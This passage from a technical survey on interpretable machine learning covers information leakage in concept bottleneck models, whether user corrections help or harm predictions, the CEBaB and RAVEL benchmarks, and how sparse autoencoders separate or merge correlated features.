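Vandenhirtz and colleagues report that their approach makes corrections significantly more effective on synthetic data and natural images. CUB is a favourable test for it because the species-level labels contain no unusual individuals, so spreading a correction according to a species' typical pattern will rarely look wrong. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the same type of dependence to a trained bottleneck model without retraining it from scratch.

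The two views are compatible if the model keeps evidence from an attribute's own pixels separate from what it infers from correlated attributes. Suppose the belly's pixels indicate white, with log-odds of −3 for yellow. At r = 0.9, a yellow breast adds ln(0.95/0.05), or about +2.9, if the belly's pixels depend only on the belly. The combined estimate is close to 50%. For birds without this correlation, a user could drop the second term and get 5%, but not if the detector merged the two sources during training.

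Träuble and colleagues give related reasons not to build correlations into the representation. A model may have to work on data with different correlations, users may want to change one attribute alone, and decisions about people shouldn't depend on attributes that merely correlate with a protected one.

Other models add a direction to the relations between concepts. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) distinguishes models that learn correlations from models that use a known or learned causal graph, and *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes graphs in which some concepts are parents of others. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting a concept improved the predictions for concepts downstream in the graph, which didn't happen in the competing models. The final answer improved by a similar amount in all the models, so the benefit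 was mainly in predicting the concepts.

Some correlated attributes, such as a bird's yellow breast and yellow belly, don't cause each other, so a graph with only one-way arrows would need a common cause, such as the species. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the designer draw two-way links for such pairs and one-way links for hierarchies such as "clothes" and "tops". The designer can also group mutually exclusive concepts, such as "small" and "medium-sized", for which a change in one should change the other. But the graph only restricts which concepts may influence one another, so a unit labelled "yellow belly" still has to learn what a yellow belly looks like from its training images.

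## Information leakage through the concept scores

A concept bottleneck model gives its label predictor one score per concept, and a score such as 0.83 can carry more information than a yes or no. During training, these scores can come to encode information about the label that the named concepts don't contain. Researchers call this information leakage. It helps explain why one x-ray model got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues replaced its predicted findings with the true ones.

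### One bit from a pair of red wings

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A)

The entropy H(B) is the uncertainty about B, and H(B | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once A is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose two equally common species both have red wings, and a model outputs 0.9 for "red wings" on every bird of the first species and 0.7 on every bird of the second. Identifying the species takes one bit of information. The score provides that full bit, while the true concept provides no information about the species because it is present in every bird.

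Concept accuracy doesn't reveal this, because both scores count as "present", which is correct for every bird. A label predictor that puts the boundary at 0.8 also classifies every bird correctly. But if a user correctly confirms that the wings are red and sets the score to 1, the predictor assigns every bird to the first species, and species accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

In this example, the leaked information is about the answer, but a concept's score can also contain more information about another concept than its true label does. Suppose half of all birds have a yellow breast and half have a yellow belly, independently. The breast score is 0.9 or 0.7 for a yellow breast and 0.3 or 0.1 for any other, with the higher value in each pair used when the belly is yellow. This score always distinguishes yellow breasts from others correctly, but it also contains a full bit of information about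 the belly, even though the two labels share no information.

### Leakage, correlated labels and proxies

A concept score leaks information about another concept only if it carries more than the true label does, so correlation between labels isn't leakage. If the breast and belly concepts are each present in half of the images and their correlation is 0.9, the true breast label carries 0.71 bits about the belly. A perfect breast detector carries the same 0.71 bits without any leakage.

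A proxy concerns which part of the image the network uses. An encoder could use only the wings and still output 0.7 for the second species because its red is duller, which would be leakage without a proxy. Conversely, a belly unit that uses only the breast is a proxy, but it shows no leakage if the breast and belly always match.

When the belly and breast labels have a correlation of 0.9, the true belly label carries 0.71 bits of information about the breast label. A belly unit that copies the breast label carries one full bit. The extra 0.29 bits are leakage between concepts, even if the unit outputs only yes or no.

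### Soft scores and hard answers

In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores let a label predictor use information about other concepts or about the answer, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026). *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports that their work also showed that sequentially trained models leak about as much as jointly trained ones.

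Sequentially trained models can leak information even though the encoder never learns from the species labels. An encoder trained only on concept labels will still be more confident about some species than others, and the label predictor, which trains afterwards on the encoder's scores, can pick up that pattern.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini et al.) distinguishes three kinds of model. Soft and logit models both train the concept predictor and the label predictor jointly, but soft models pass probabilities to the label predictor, while logit models pass unbounded raw scores. Hard models train the two parts independently and round each concept to yes or no. Rounding erases the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, and independent training doesn't reward the concept predictor for using such differences to pass on extra information about the label.

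Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by construction, which is slightly too strong. A yes-or-no answer can carry up to one bit of information about the species. If workers mark red wings in 70% of the photographs of one species and 30% of the other, the label carries only 0.12 bits about the species. The answers of an encoder that says "yes" for every bird of the first species and "no" for every bird of the second carry a full bit each. Hard answers limit leakage, but when the labels for individual photographs are noisy, that limit is well above zero.

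### Measuring leakage

The version of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026 defines a score for each kind of leakage. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i compares what the predicted concept ĉᵢ and the true concept cᵢ reveal about the answer y:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

The interconcept leakage (ICL) of a pair compares the information that two predicted concepts share with the information that their true labels share:

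ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Both run from 0 to 1, and a model's overall scores are averages over its concepts or pairs of concepts. The red wings have a CTL of 1.

A less extreme case uses an illustrative task from Parisini and colleagues, in which the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. If the concepts are independent and each is present in half of the examples, the answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the first concept provides 0.31 bits of information about it. Suppose the first unit outputs 0.05 when both concepts are absent, 0.4 when only the second is present, and 0.95 when the first is present. Its yes-or-no predictions for the first concept are all correct, but its score also determines the task's answer completely. Its CTL is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or 0.62. In the trained networks, the scores for the first concept came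 to resemble the distribution of the answer when the concept loss had a very low weight (λ = 0.01).

To test whether the usual measures predict what happens when someone corrects a model, the researchers set all concepts to their true values and compared the resulting accuracy with that of a separate label predictor trained on true concepts. The table shows three pairs of models with similar scores on these measures.

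| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Points lost after full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical data | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
| Numerical data | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 |
| Flat shapes | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
| Flat shapes | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 |
| 3D shapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3D shapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 |

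In the last pair, both models predicted every concept and every answer correctly, but one lost two thirds of its accuracy when given the true concepts. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs. The older oracle impurity score varied too much between repeated measurements to do so.

Parisini and colleagues then trained soft and logit models with many different concept weights and correlated each leakage measure with the accuracy lost.

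| Data | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Numerical, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes, uncorrelated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes, correlated | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes, uncorrelated | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes, correlated | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
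| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL beat the impurity score on all eight datasets and was statistically significant on each. ICL did slightly worse than the impurity score on three datasets, so the claim that both new measures systematically outperform the old one holds only for CTL. All three measures predicted less well when the concepts were more strongly correlated, which is when a warning would be most useful.

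Some of the correlation probably reflects the concept weight, which varied by a factor of 1,000 or more. A low weight increases leakage and impairs correction, so any measure that detects a low weight would do fairly well here, but the developer already knows the weight.

Another limitation of CTL is that it compares two amounts of information without checking that they are the same information. A unit could lose all the information it should carry about the wings, gain an equal amount about the species from the background, and still score 0.

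### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues used the two measures to look for causes of leakage. More weight on the concept loss reduced leakage in soft and logit models but never eliminated it, and beyond a certain weight the models sometimes failed to learn the task or leaked more again. Raw scores leaked more than probabilities, even at the best weight. A label predictor too simple for the task also increased leakage. When they changed the task so that a linear label predictor could no longer solve it, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons, because the encoder had to perform part of the label predictor's computation.

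The most important cause of leakage for the rest of this section is an incomplete concept set, one that leaves out something the task needs. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the model detects signs of spread in the image, training will encode them in the concept scores. A doctor who corrects the tumour grade then also changes the information about spread that the model uses.

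Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. On CUB, the researchers kept 22 of the 112 concepts. A label predictor given the true values of those 22 still identified 83.6% of the birds, compared with 100% with all 112.

### Vectors and side channels

Some newer models make more room for leakage on purpose, in order to stay accurate when concepts are missing. The concept embedding model predicts two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

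vector = p · (present vector) + (1 − p) · (absent vector)

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors. A user who corrects a concept sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of its two vectors. Only p has to match the concept label, so the vectors, typically 16 numbers each, can encode almost anything else about the image. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result in which these models kept essentially the same accuracy on CUB with up to 90% of the concepts removed, so that accuracy can't depend much on the concepts.

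In ordinary bottleneck models, a stronger concept loss reduces leakage between concepts. In the embedding models, increasing the weight of the concept loss made the probabilities purer, but the vectors carried more information about other concepts.

Parisini and colleagues also found a subtler effect, which they call alignment leakage. Developers often train embedding models with random corrections, so that the label predictor learns to respond to them. After a correction, only the vector for the concept's true state reaches the label predictor. Training can therefore make that vector more informative about the label than the vector for the other state. A correction then helps partly because it selects the more informative vector, regardless of what the concept means. The effect appeared on the numerical data and CUB but not on the other three datasets. A good response to corrections therefore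 isn't evidence of low leakage in these models.

A side channel is a simpler arrangement. The hybrid model of Mahinpei and colleagues adds unlabelled units next to the concept units, and the label predictor reads both:

ŷ = f(ĉ, z)

Here z is the output of the extra units. Corrections change ĉ but not z, so they can't erase the information in z the way they erased the information about species in the red-wing example. But the label predictor may rely on z and ignore the concepts, which would make the model an ordinary network with some concept predictions attached.

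### Forcing each score to carry only its concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual concept loss requires each unit to contain its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. A unit with enough capacity could encode the whole image without violating the objective.

Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds the missing requirement. For yes-or-no concepts, it pulls each raw score towards a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and adds random noise with variance 1. The penalty for a raw score of m before noise, when the concept is present, is

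γ · (m − 3)²/2

where γ sets its strength. If the score depends only on the concept, the penalty can fall to zero. If it also varies with the species, it can't.

In the red-wing example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 correspond to raw scores of about 2.2 and 0.85. With the noise added, the best guess at the species from this score alone would be right about 75% of the time instead of always. The encoder could overcome the noise by moving the two species further apart, say to 3 + s and 3 − s, but this adds a penalty of γ · s²/2 per bird. The noisy score then carries at most ½ · ln(1 + s²) of information about the species, in the same units as the training loss, which is always less than s²/2. With γ at 1 or above, the penalty for leaking is therefore larger than any reduction in the training loss it brings.

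Correction is also simpler because "present" now has a definite raw score, whereas Koh and colleagues had to substitute a percentile of the training scores. Almudévar and colleagues report that their models were easier to interpret and correct than existing alternatives.

But a minimal model can't tell the two red-winged species apart. If wing colour is the only concept, the model will be right half of the time, and more training won't help. A disagreement about leakage centres on whether this is a fault in the model or accurately reflects what the concepts can support.

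### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, because nobody can list in advance everything a task will need and labels are expensive. People won't use a model that is much less accurate than the alternatives, so the label predictor needs information that a pure representation of the named concepts cannot supply. He concludes that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it.

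He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, which are easiest to state for a model with a side channel:

- Sufficiency: the side channel contains (approximately) everything the image reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts.
- Localisation: whatever a true concept adds about the answer is found in that concept's own score, where a correction can change it.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages sufficiency by adding a term to the training loss that measures the error of the answer when every concept is set to its true value. The label predictor already has the true concepts in this case, so the side channel can reduce the error only by supplying information they lack. The term does not require localisation, but he expects it to emerge because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the unit that the correction changes is simpler than storing it a second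 time elsewhere.

He tested this on CUB with 22 concepts. Before any correction, a hybrid model with 500 extra units, trained with the new term, identified 73.3% of the birds, while an independently trained bottleneck model, which leaks very little, identified 47.6%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 93.7% and 93.9%, and the hybrid model remained more accurate during correction. Without the new term, large hybrid models hardly responded to corrections.

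Another experiment supports the idea that localisation can emerge without a direct incentive. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, but during training he overwrote 22 of its units with the true concepts and penalised wrong answers. The network learned to respond to corrections. When those units were not overwritten, they also predicted their concepts with an average AUROC of 80.8%.

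Results on other data were similar, with exceptions. On AwA2 with only nine of 85 attributes, jointly trained models without a side channel started out more accurate than the independent model but lost accuracy as corrections were applied, because the corrections overwrote the information leaked through the concept scores.

The 26-point gap on CUB reflects more than missing information. Parisini and colleagues reached 83.6% accuracy using the true values of 22 concepts and a more flexible label predictor. If the two sets of 22 concepts are comparable, most of the independent model's errors come from mispredicted concepts or from its linear label predictor. Better concept prediction could therefore close part of the gap without leakage.

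### Is a leaky model less interpretable?

Espinosa Zarlenga also disputes that leakage makes a model harder to interpret, at least by the measures researchers use. For each species, he listed the five units with the largest weights in the label predictor. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models with different random starts shared 4.45, and a hybrid model trained without the new term shared only 2.01 with the independent one.

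This is good evidence that the hybrid model uses the named concepts much as the independent model does, but weaker evidence that it relies mainly on them. Five hundred units with small weights can together outweigh five units with large ones, and the hybrid model's extra accuracy must come from something besides the named concepts.

He replies that a partial explanation is still useful. When concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't explain more than a leaky one, and it makes more mistakes. Parisini and colleagues take the opposite view for high-risk uses. They advise concluding that the task doesn't suit a concept-based approach with that dataset if the true concepts don't predict the answer well and nobody can label more of them.

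In the biopsy example, a leaky model may recommend the right treatment more often, which supports Espinosa Zarlenga's position. But a doctor looking at the tumour grade cannot tell that the recommendation depends on signs of spread, or how much. A side channel at least keeps that information out of the tumour grade, so his position is much more convincing for hybrid models than for leakage inside the concept scores.

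### A correction that moves the error

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese et al., October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga also co-authored, proves that the two conditions don't make corrections safe. The paper defines a correction as harmful if it raises the average error of the answer.

The proof uses an example with one named concept C and one omitted factor U, each present half of the time. The answer is C + b · U, where b is a large number, here 10. The encoder gets C wrong in 1% of cases. The side channel records whether U matches the predicted concept (0) or differs from it (1), and the label predictor recovers U by combining this value with the predicted concept.

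Suppose C is 1 and U is 0, so the right answer is 1, but the encoder wrongly predicts that C is 0.

| | Concept | Side channel | Inferred U | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 (match) | 0 | 0 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 (match) | 1 | 11 |

Before the correction, the answer is off by 1. The user then fixes the concept, but the side channel still encodes "match", which was true only of the wrong prediction. The label predictor now infers the wrong U, and the answer is off by 10. Over all cases, the mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. If the encoder is wrong with probability p, the mean squared error rises from p to b² · p.

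In this example, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits. Making p smaller and b larger can bring sufficiency arbitrarily close to perfect and make the harm arbitrarily large.

The theorem is correct but narrower than "arbitrarily harmful" suggests. The harm grows without limit because b does, while the share of wrong answers is 1% both before and after the correction. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the representation alone could guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the label predictor. His training term would discourage this particular side channel. A side channel that recorded U directly would reduce the error after correction to zero.

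### Correcting some concepts and not others

A more practical objection is that his term applies only to the model after every concept has been corrected. Users rarely correct them all, because a model may have a hundred concepts and someone in a hurry will check two or three.

Correcting only some concepts can make a prediction worse even if correcting all of them doesn't. Suppose a label predictor computes 1 + 4 · (yellow breast) − 4 · (yellow belly) and converts the result into the probability of the right species. The bird has both features, but the encoder has missed both. The two errors cancel, so the probability is 73%, the same as with the true values. If the user corrects only the belly, it drops to 5%. Correcting the breast as well brings it back to 73%. This can happen without leakage if the partly corrected concepts form a combination that was rare in the label predictor's training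 data. Correlations between attributes make such combinations rare.

Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second term, the monotonic loss. During training they pick a random set of already corrected concepts, correct one more, and penalise any increase in error:

max(0, error after the extra correction − error before it)

They let this term change only the side channel and the label predictor. If it could also change the concept predictions, the model could avoid the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately.

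They first tested it on their artificial data with named and unnamed concepts, training 10,500 models and trying every possible order of corrections. Without the full-correction term or the monotonic loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The full-correction term made full correction beneficial on average, but partial corrections still caused harm. Adding the monotonic loss cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%, and at moderate weights the two terms changed task accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points. Harm from full correction was greater when the answer depended more on the unnamed concepts. These patterns held whether or not named and unnamed concepts were correlated.

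For CUB, they drew 80 different sets of 50 attributes from the original 312, using the labels of individual photographs. They trained three hybrid models on each set and tried 512 random orders of correction. "Harm" in the table is the increase in average logarithmic loss, and dashes mark averages that they do not report as numbers.

| | Neither term | Full-correction term | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
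| Harm after full correction | 0.0198 | −0.0019 | – |
| Largest partial harm | – | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful state | – | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species accuracy | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Concept error (mean squared) | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The 91.2% includes orders that do negligible harm, because an order counts as harmful if the loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any point before the end. The largest partial harm, 0.0054, corresponds to a fall of about half a per cent in the probability given to the right species, for example from 80% to 79.6%. The harm may be greater for individual birds, because the measure averages over all test photographs and a correction that helps most birds can worsen the answer for a few. The monotonic loss clearly makes harm both rarer and smaller, but there was little harm on CUB without it.

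Verghese and colleagues also mention that random orders include combinations no sensible user would create. Someone who corrects the label for a yellow breast will probably look at the belly next. Training on the orders people follow might protect them better, but it would require data on how they choose those orders.

Low harm from corrections is not enough reason to choose a model. Corrections would never harm a label predictor that ignored its concept units, and its monotonic loss would be zero. The CUB models trained with the full-correction term may be close to this case. Setting all 50 concepts to their labelled values lowered their loss by only 0.0019, so a user would gain almost nothing by correcting the concepts.

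## Labelled attributes in text and language models

A single attribute is easier to change in a text than in a photograph of a bird, where it is hard to alter one feature without disturbing the rest. Researchers can therefore ask people to change one attribute of an example by hand, then run a model on both versions. In language models, they can also change an attribute inside the network and check whether the model's other answers stay the same.

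### Reviews with one aspect rewritten

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) began with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote them as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The edits brought the dataset to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text as positive, negative or, if the text didn't mention them, unknown, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label was the one the editor had aimed for.

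If good food and good service usually go together, few ordinary reviews praise the food and criticize the service. The edits provide such reviews. They also make it possible to measure directly how much each aspect affects the ratings given by people and by a model. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive. BERT is a language model that Abraham and colleagues trained to predict the rating.

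| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real effects. This is fair for food and noise, but a change in service shifts BERT's ratings about 45% more than it shifts people's, and a change in ambiance shifts them about 37% more. BERT may be using good service as evidence of good food, as one would expect if the aspects are correlated in its training reviews.

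### Scoring an explanation against an edit

BERT outputs a probability for each number of stars. The measured effect of an edit is its output for the edited review minus its output for the original, which is the causal concept effect for a single review. An explanation method has to predict this effect without seeing the edited review. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which an edit makes the food worse:

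| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the original | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Output for the edited review | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Measured effect | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Effect predicted by the explanation | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

Abraham and colleagues compare the last two rows in three ways. The cosine distance, which depends only on direction, is 0.02, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. The difference in length, which ignores direction, is 0.30. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance, which reflects both, is 0.32. So this explanation correctly predicts which ratings become more likely, but underestimates the change.

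The next table gives the average errors for BERT. Lower is better.

| Method | How it predicts the effect | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Subtracts two random outputs | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Sampling baseline | Runs BERT on another review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Difference of averages | Compares all reviews with and without the aspect value | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
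| S-Learner | Fits a regression from all four aspects to BERT's output | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | Removes the directions that predict the aspect from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | Retrains the language model to forget the aspect | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the prediction among the concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| TCAV | Uses the derivative along a concept vector | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

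The sampling baseline is very simple. To predict how BERT's output would change if the food got worse, it finds a real review with bad food and the same service, ambiance and noise, and runs BERT on that. It had the lowest error for the size of the change and nearly the lowest for its direction. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the field needs better explanation methods.

However, the baseline needs a classifier to predict the aspect labels first, and then a review with the right combination of aspects. Four aspects with three values each give 81 combinations, which is manageable, but with the 112 attributes of CUB there would often be no matching example.

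TCAV predicted the direction no better than a random guess, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. The adapted version's input doesn't include whether an edit makes the food better or worse, so it gives the same prediction for both. INLP lacks this information too, yet it had the lowest error for direction, probably because it removes the aspect from the review's own activations. This should lower the rating if the food was good and raise it if the food was bad.

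The difference of averages ignores the other aspects, while S-Learner takes them into account. S-Learner did better on all three measures, and correlation between the aspects probably explains much of the gap.

Even a perfect explanation would have some error here, because two people can carry out the same edit differently. Some edits also change more than they should. For example, one edit changed "hated" to "loved" in "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three of five workers read the first version as a complaint about the ambiance, and most found no opinion on ambiance in the second. The jump from one star to five is therefore recorded as an effect of ambiance, although the edit reversed the verdict on the whole visit.

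### Moving Paris to Asia

While CEBaB changes the text that a model reads, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) changes the model's activations. It tests whether an interpretability method can find the part of the activations that represents one attribute of an entity and no other. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Huang, Wu and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and kept only entities and prompts for which it usually gave the right answer.

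Suppose a method claims to have found where the model represents a city's continent. The test has five steps:

1. Give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", to which it answers "Europe".
2. Give it "Tokyo is a large city" and record the activations at "Tokyo" in one layer.
3. Run the Paris prompt again, but replace the supposed continent part of the activations at "Paris" with Tokyo's.
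4. Check whether the answer changes to "Asia".
5. Make the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak", and check whether the answer is still "French".

The cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute takes the new value. The isolation score is the share in which the other attributes keep their old values. The final score is the average of the two. A method that replaced nothing would score about 50%, because its cause score would be near 0% and its isolation score near 100%.

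Country and continent are hard to separate because the country determines the continent. If an intervention changes Paris's continent to Asia but keeps its country as France, or changes its country to Japan but keeps its continent as Europe, the model has to represent a combination that no real city has. The model may also not represent the two attributes separately. If it infers "Europe" from "France", changing the country should also change the continent, and a low isolation score would be accurate. Replacing Paris's country with Berlin's wouldn't show whether the model makes this inference, since both cities are in Europe.

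Other links are more trivial. Time zone names, such as "Asia/Shanghai", usually begin with a continent, so changing the continent will often change the time zone too.

### How well the methods separate attributes

The first three columns of scores are for cities that were not in the training data. The last two are averages over all five kinds of entity, first for entities that were not in the training data and then for new prompts about entities that were. All scores are percentages.

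| Method | City: cause | City: isolation | City: average | All kinds, new entities | All kinds, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all activations | | | | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask (DBM) | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 49.8 |
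| Neuron mask, multi-task | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Learned directions (DAS) | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Learned directions, multi-task (MDAS) | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DBM learns which neurons to replace, while DAS learns directions that can involve many neurons. Both train on examples of successful replacements, and their multi-task versions also train on keeping the other attributes unchanged. MDAS therefore trains for both halves of the score, so its lead is partly expected, although the test uses new entities or new prompts. Several methods score below 50%, which one could get by replacing nothing.

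For a city's country, DAS had a cause score of 83.8% but an isolation score of only 30.1%. MDAS raised the isolation score to 82.7% but lowered the cause score to 65.6%. Huang and colleagues report that MDAS separated continents from the other attributes far better than DAS, but neither method could separate country from language or latitude from longitude.

The isolation score can hide such a pair because it averages over five other attributes. If four of them each stayed the same after 95% of the replacements, the average of 82.7% would mean that the fifth stayed the same after only about a third.

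The results also confirm that a readable attribute isn't necessarily easy to control. A linear probe in an early layer identified the continent of unfamiliar cities with 96% accuracy. But when Huang and colleagues replaced the directions that the adversarial probe found in a later layer, the continent changed in only 21% of cases.

Changing one attribute without affecting the others was harder for verbs than for cities. With DAS, the past tense changed to that of the other verb 92% of the time, but the other attributes stayed the same only 12% of the time. With MDAS, the other attributes stayed the same 88% of the time, but the past tense changed only 1% of the time. This makes sense because a past tense such as "sealed" identifies the verb, and therefore its meaning, pronunciation and other forms, much as a bird's species determines its labels in CUB.

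### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without any labels. It turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of numbers h, called latents, and reconstructs the activations from them:

- h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
- x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In its basic form, the autoencoder minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|hᵢ|. The first term penalises the error between the input x and its reconstruction x̂, and the second keeps most latents hᵢ at zero for each input. Researchers hope that each latent will then stand for one recognisable feature.

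In Huang and colleagues' test, the autoencoder turned 4,096 activations into 16,384 latents, and a linear classifier selected the latents for each attribute. Replacing those latents often changed too little or too much. For language, the isolation score was 92% but the cause score was 5%. For country, the isolation score was 40% and the cause score was 70%. The autoencoder's reconstruction is also imperfect, so using it alters the activations slightly even before any replacement.

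*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied RAVEL and seven other measures to more than 200 sparse autoencoders. Its version of RAVEL uses more supervision because it trains a mask to choose which latents to transfer from Tokyo to Paris, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Of the seven designs, the Matryoshka autoencoder scored highest on RAVEL at the usual levels of sparsity. It trains nested groups of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it. The basic design scored lowest on RAVEL.

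Another of their tests starts with a classifier that should predict only a person's profession but has also learned gender. The researchers set a small number of gender-related latents to zero and measure how much the classifier's accuracy on profession improves. Here too, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, but not on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Most other designs got worse at this test as the number of latents grew. Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of how well a design separated profession from gender, since Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct the activations slightly worse than several rivals.

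### How correlated features merge

An autoencoder with too few latents can mix correlated features even if the network represents them separately. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show this in *Feature Hedging* with two perpendicular features and an autoencoder with one latent.

Suppose the latent is active exactly when f₁ is present. To reconstruct the activations with the smallest squared error, its direction should be the difference of means, as in the worked example with the yellow breast and belly:

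f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | no f₁)] · f₂

If the features are independent, the bracket is zero and the latent is pure. Otherwise, mixing in some f₂ improves the reconstruction. The table compares this prediction with what the trained latent learned.

| Relation | P(f₂ \| f₁) | P(f₂ \| no f₁) | Predicted amount of f₂ | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Only f₁ |
| f₂ occurs only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | f₁ and about a quarter as much f₂ |
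| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Some f₂ if the sparsity penalty is weak, none if it is strong |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | f₁ minus some f₂ |

With two latents, the autoencoder learned both correlated features correctly. Merging therefore requires both correlated features and too few latents. Chanin and colleagues think both conditions almost certainly hold in language models, where even very large autoencoders seem to miss features.

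They looked for merging in two language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing the training. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that component. The old latents shifted more along the directions of the new ones than along random directions. The effect was largest in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer but still present with 65,536. However, random directions may be too lenient a comparison, because training probably moves latents mostly along directions in which the activations vary a lot, and the new latents are likely to lie along those directions too.

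In one case that fits the explanation well, a newly added latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this component responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use mainly to link to style sheets.

More latents can cause a different problem, called absorption, when one feature implies another. For example, a latent for European cities may not activate on Paris if a more specific latent for French cities already covers it. Replacing the European latent would then not change the continent the model assigns to Paris.

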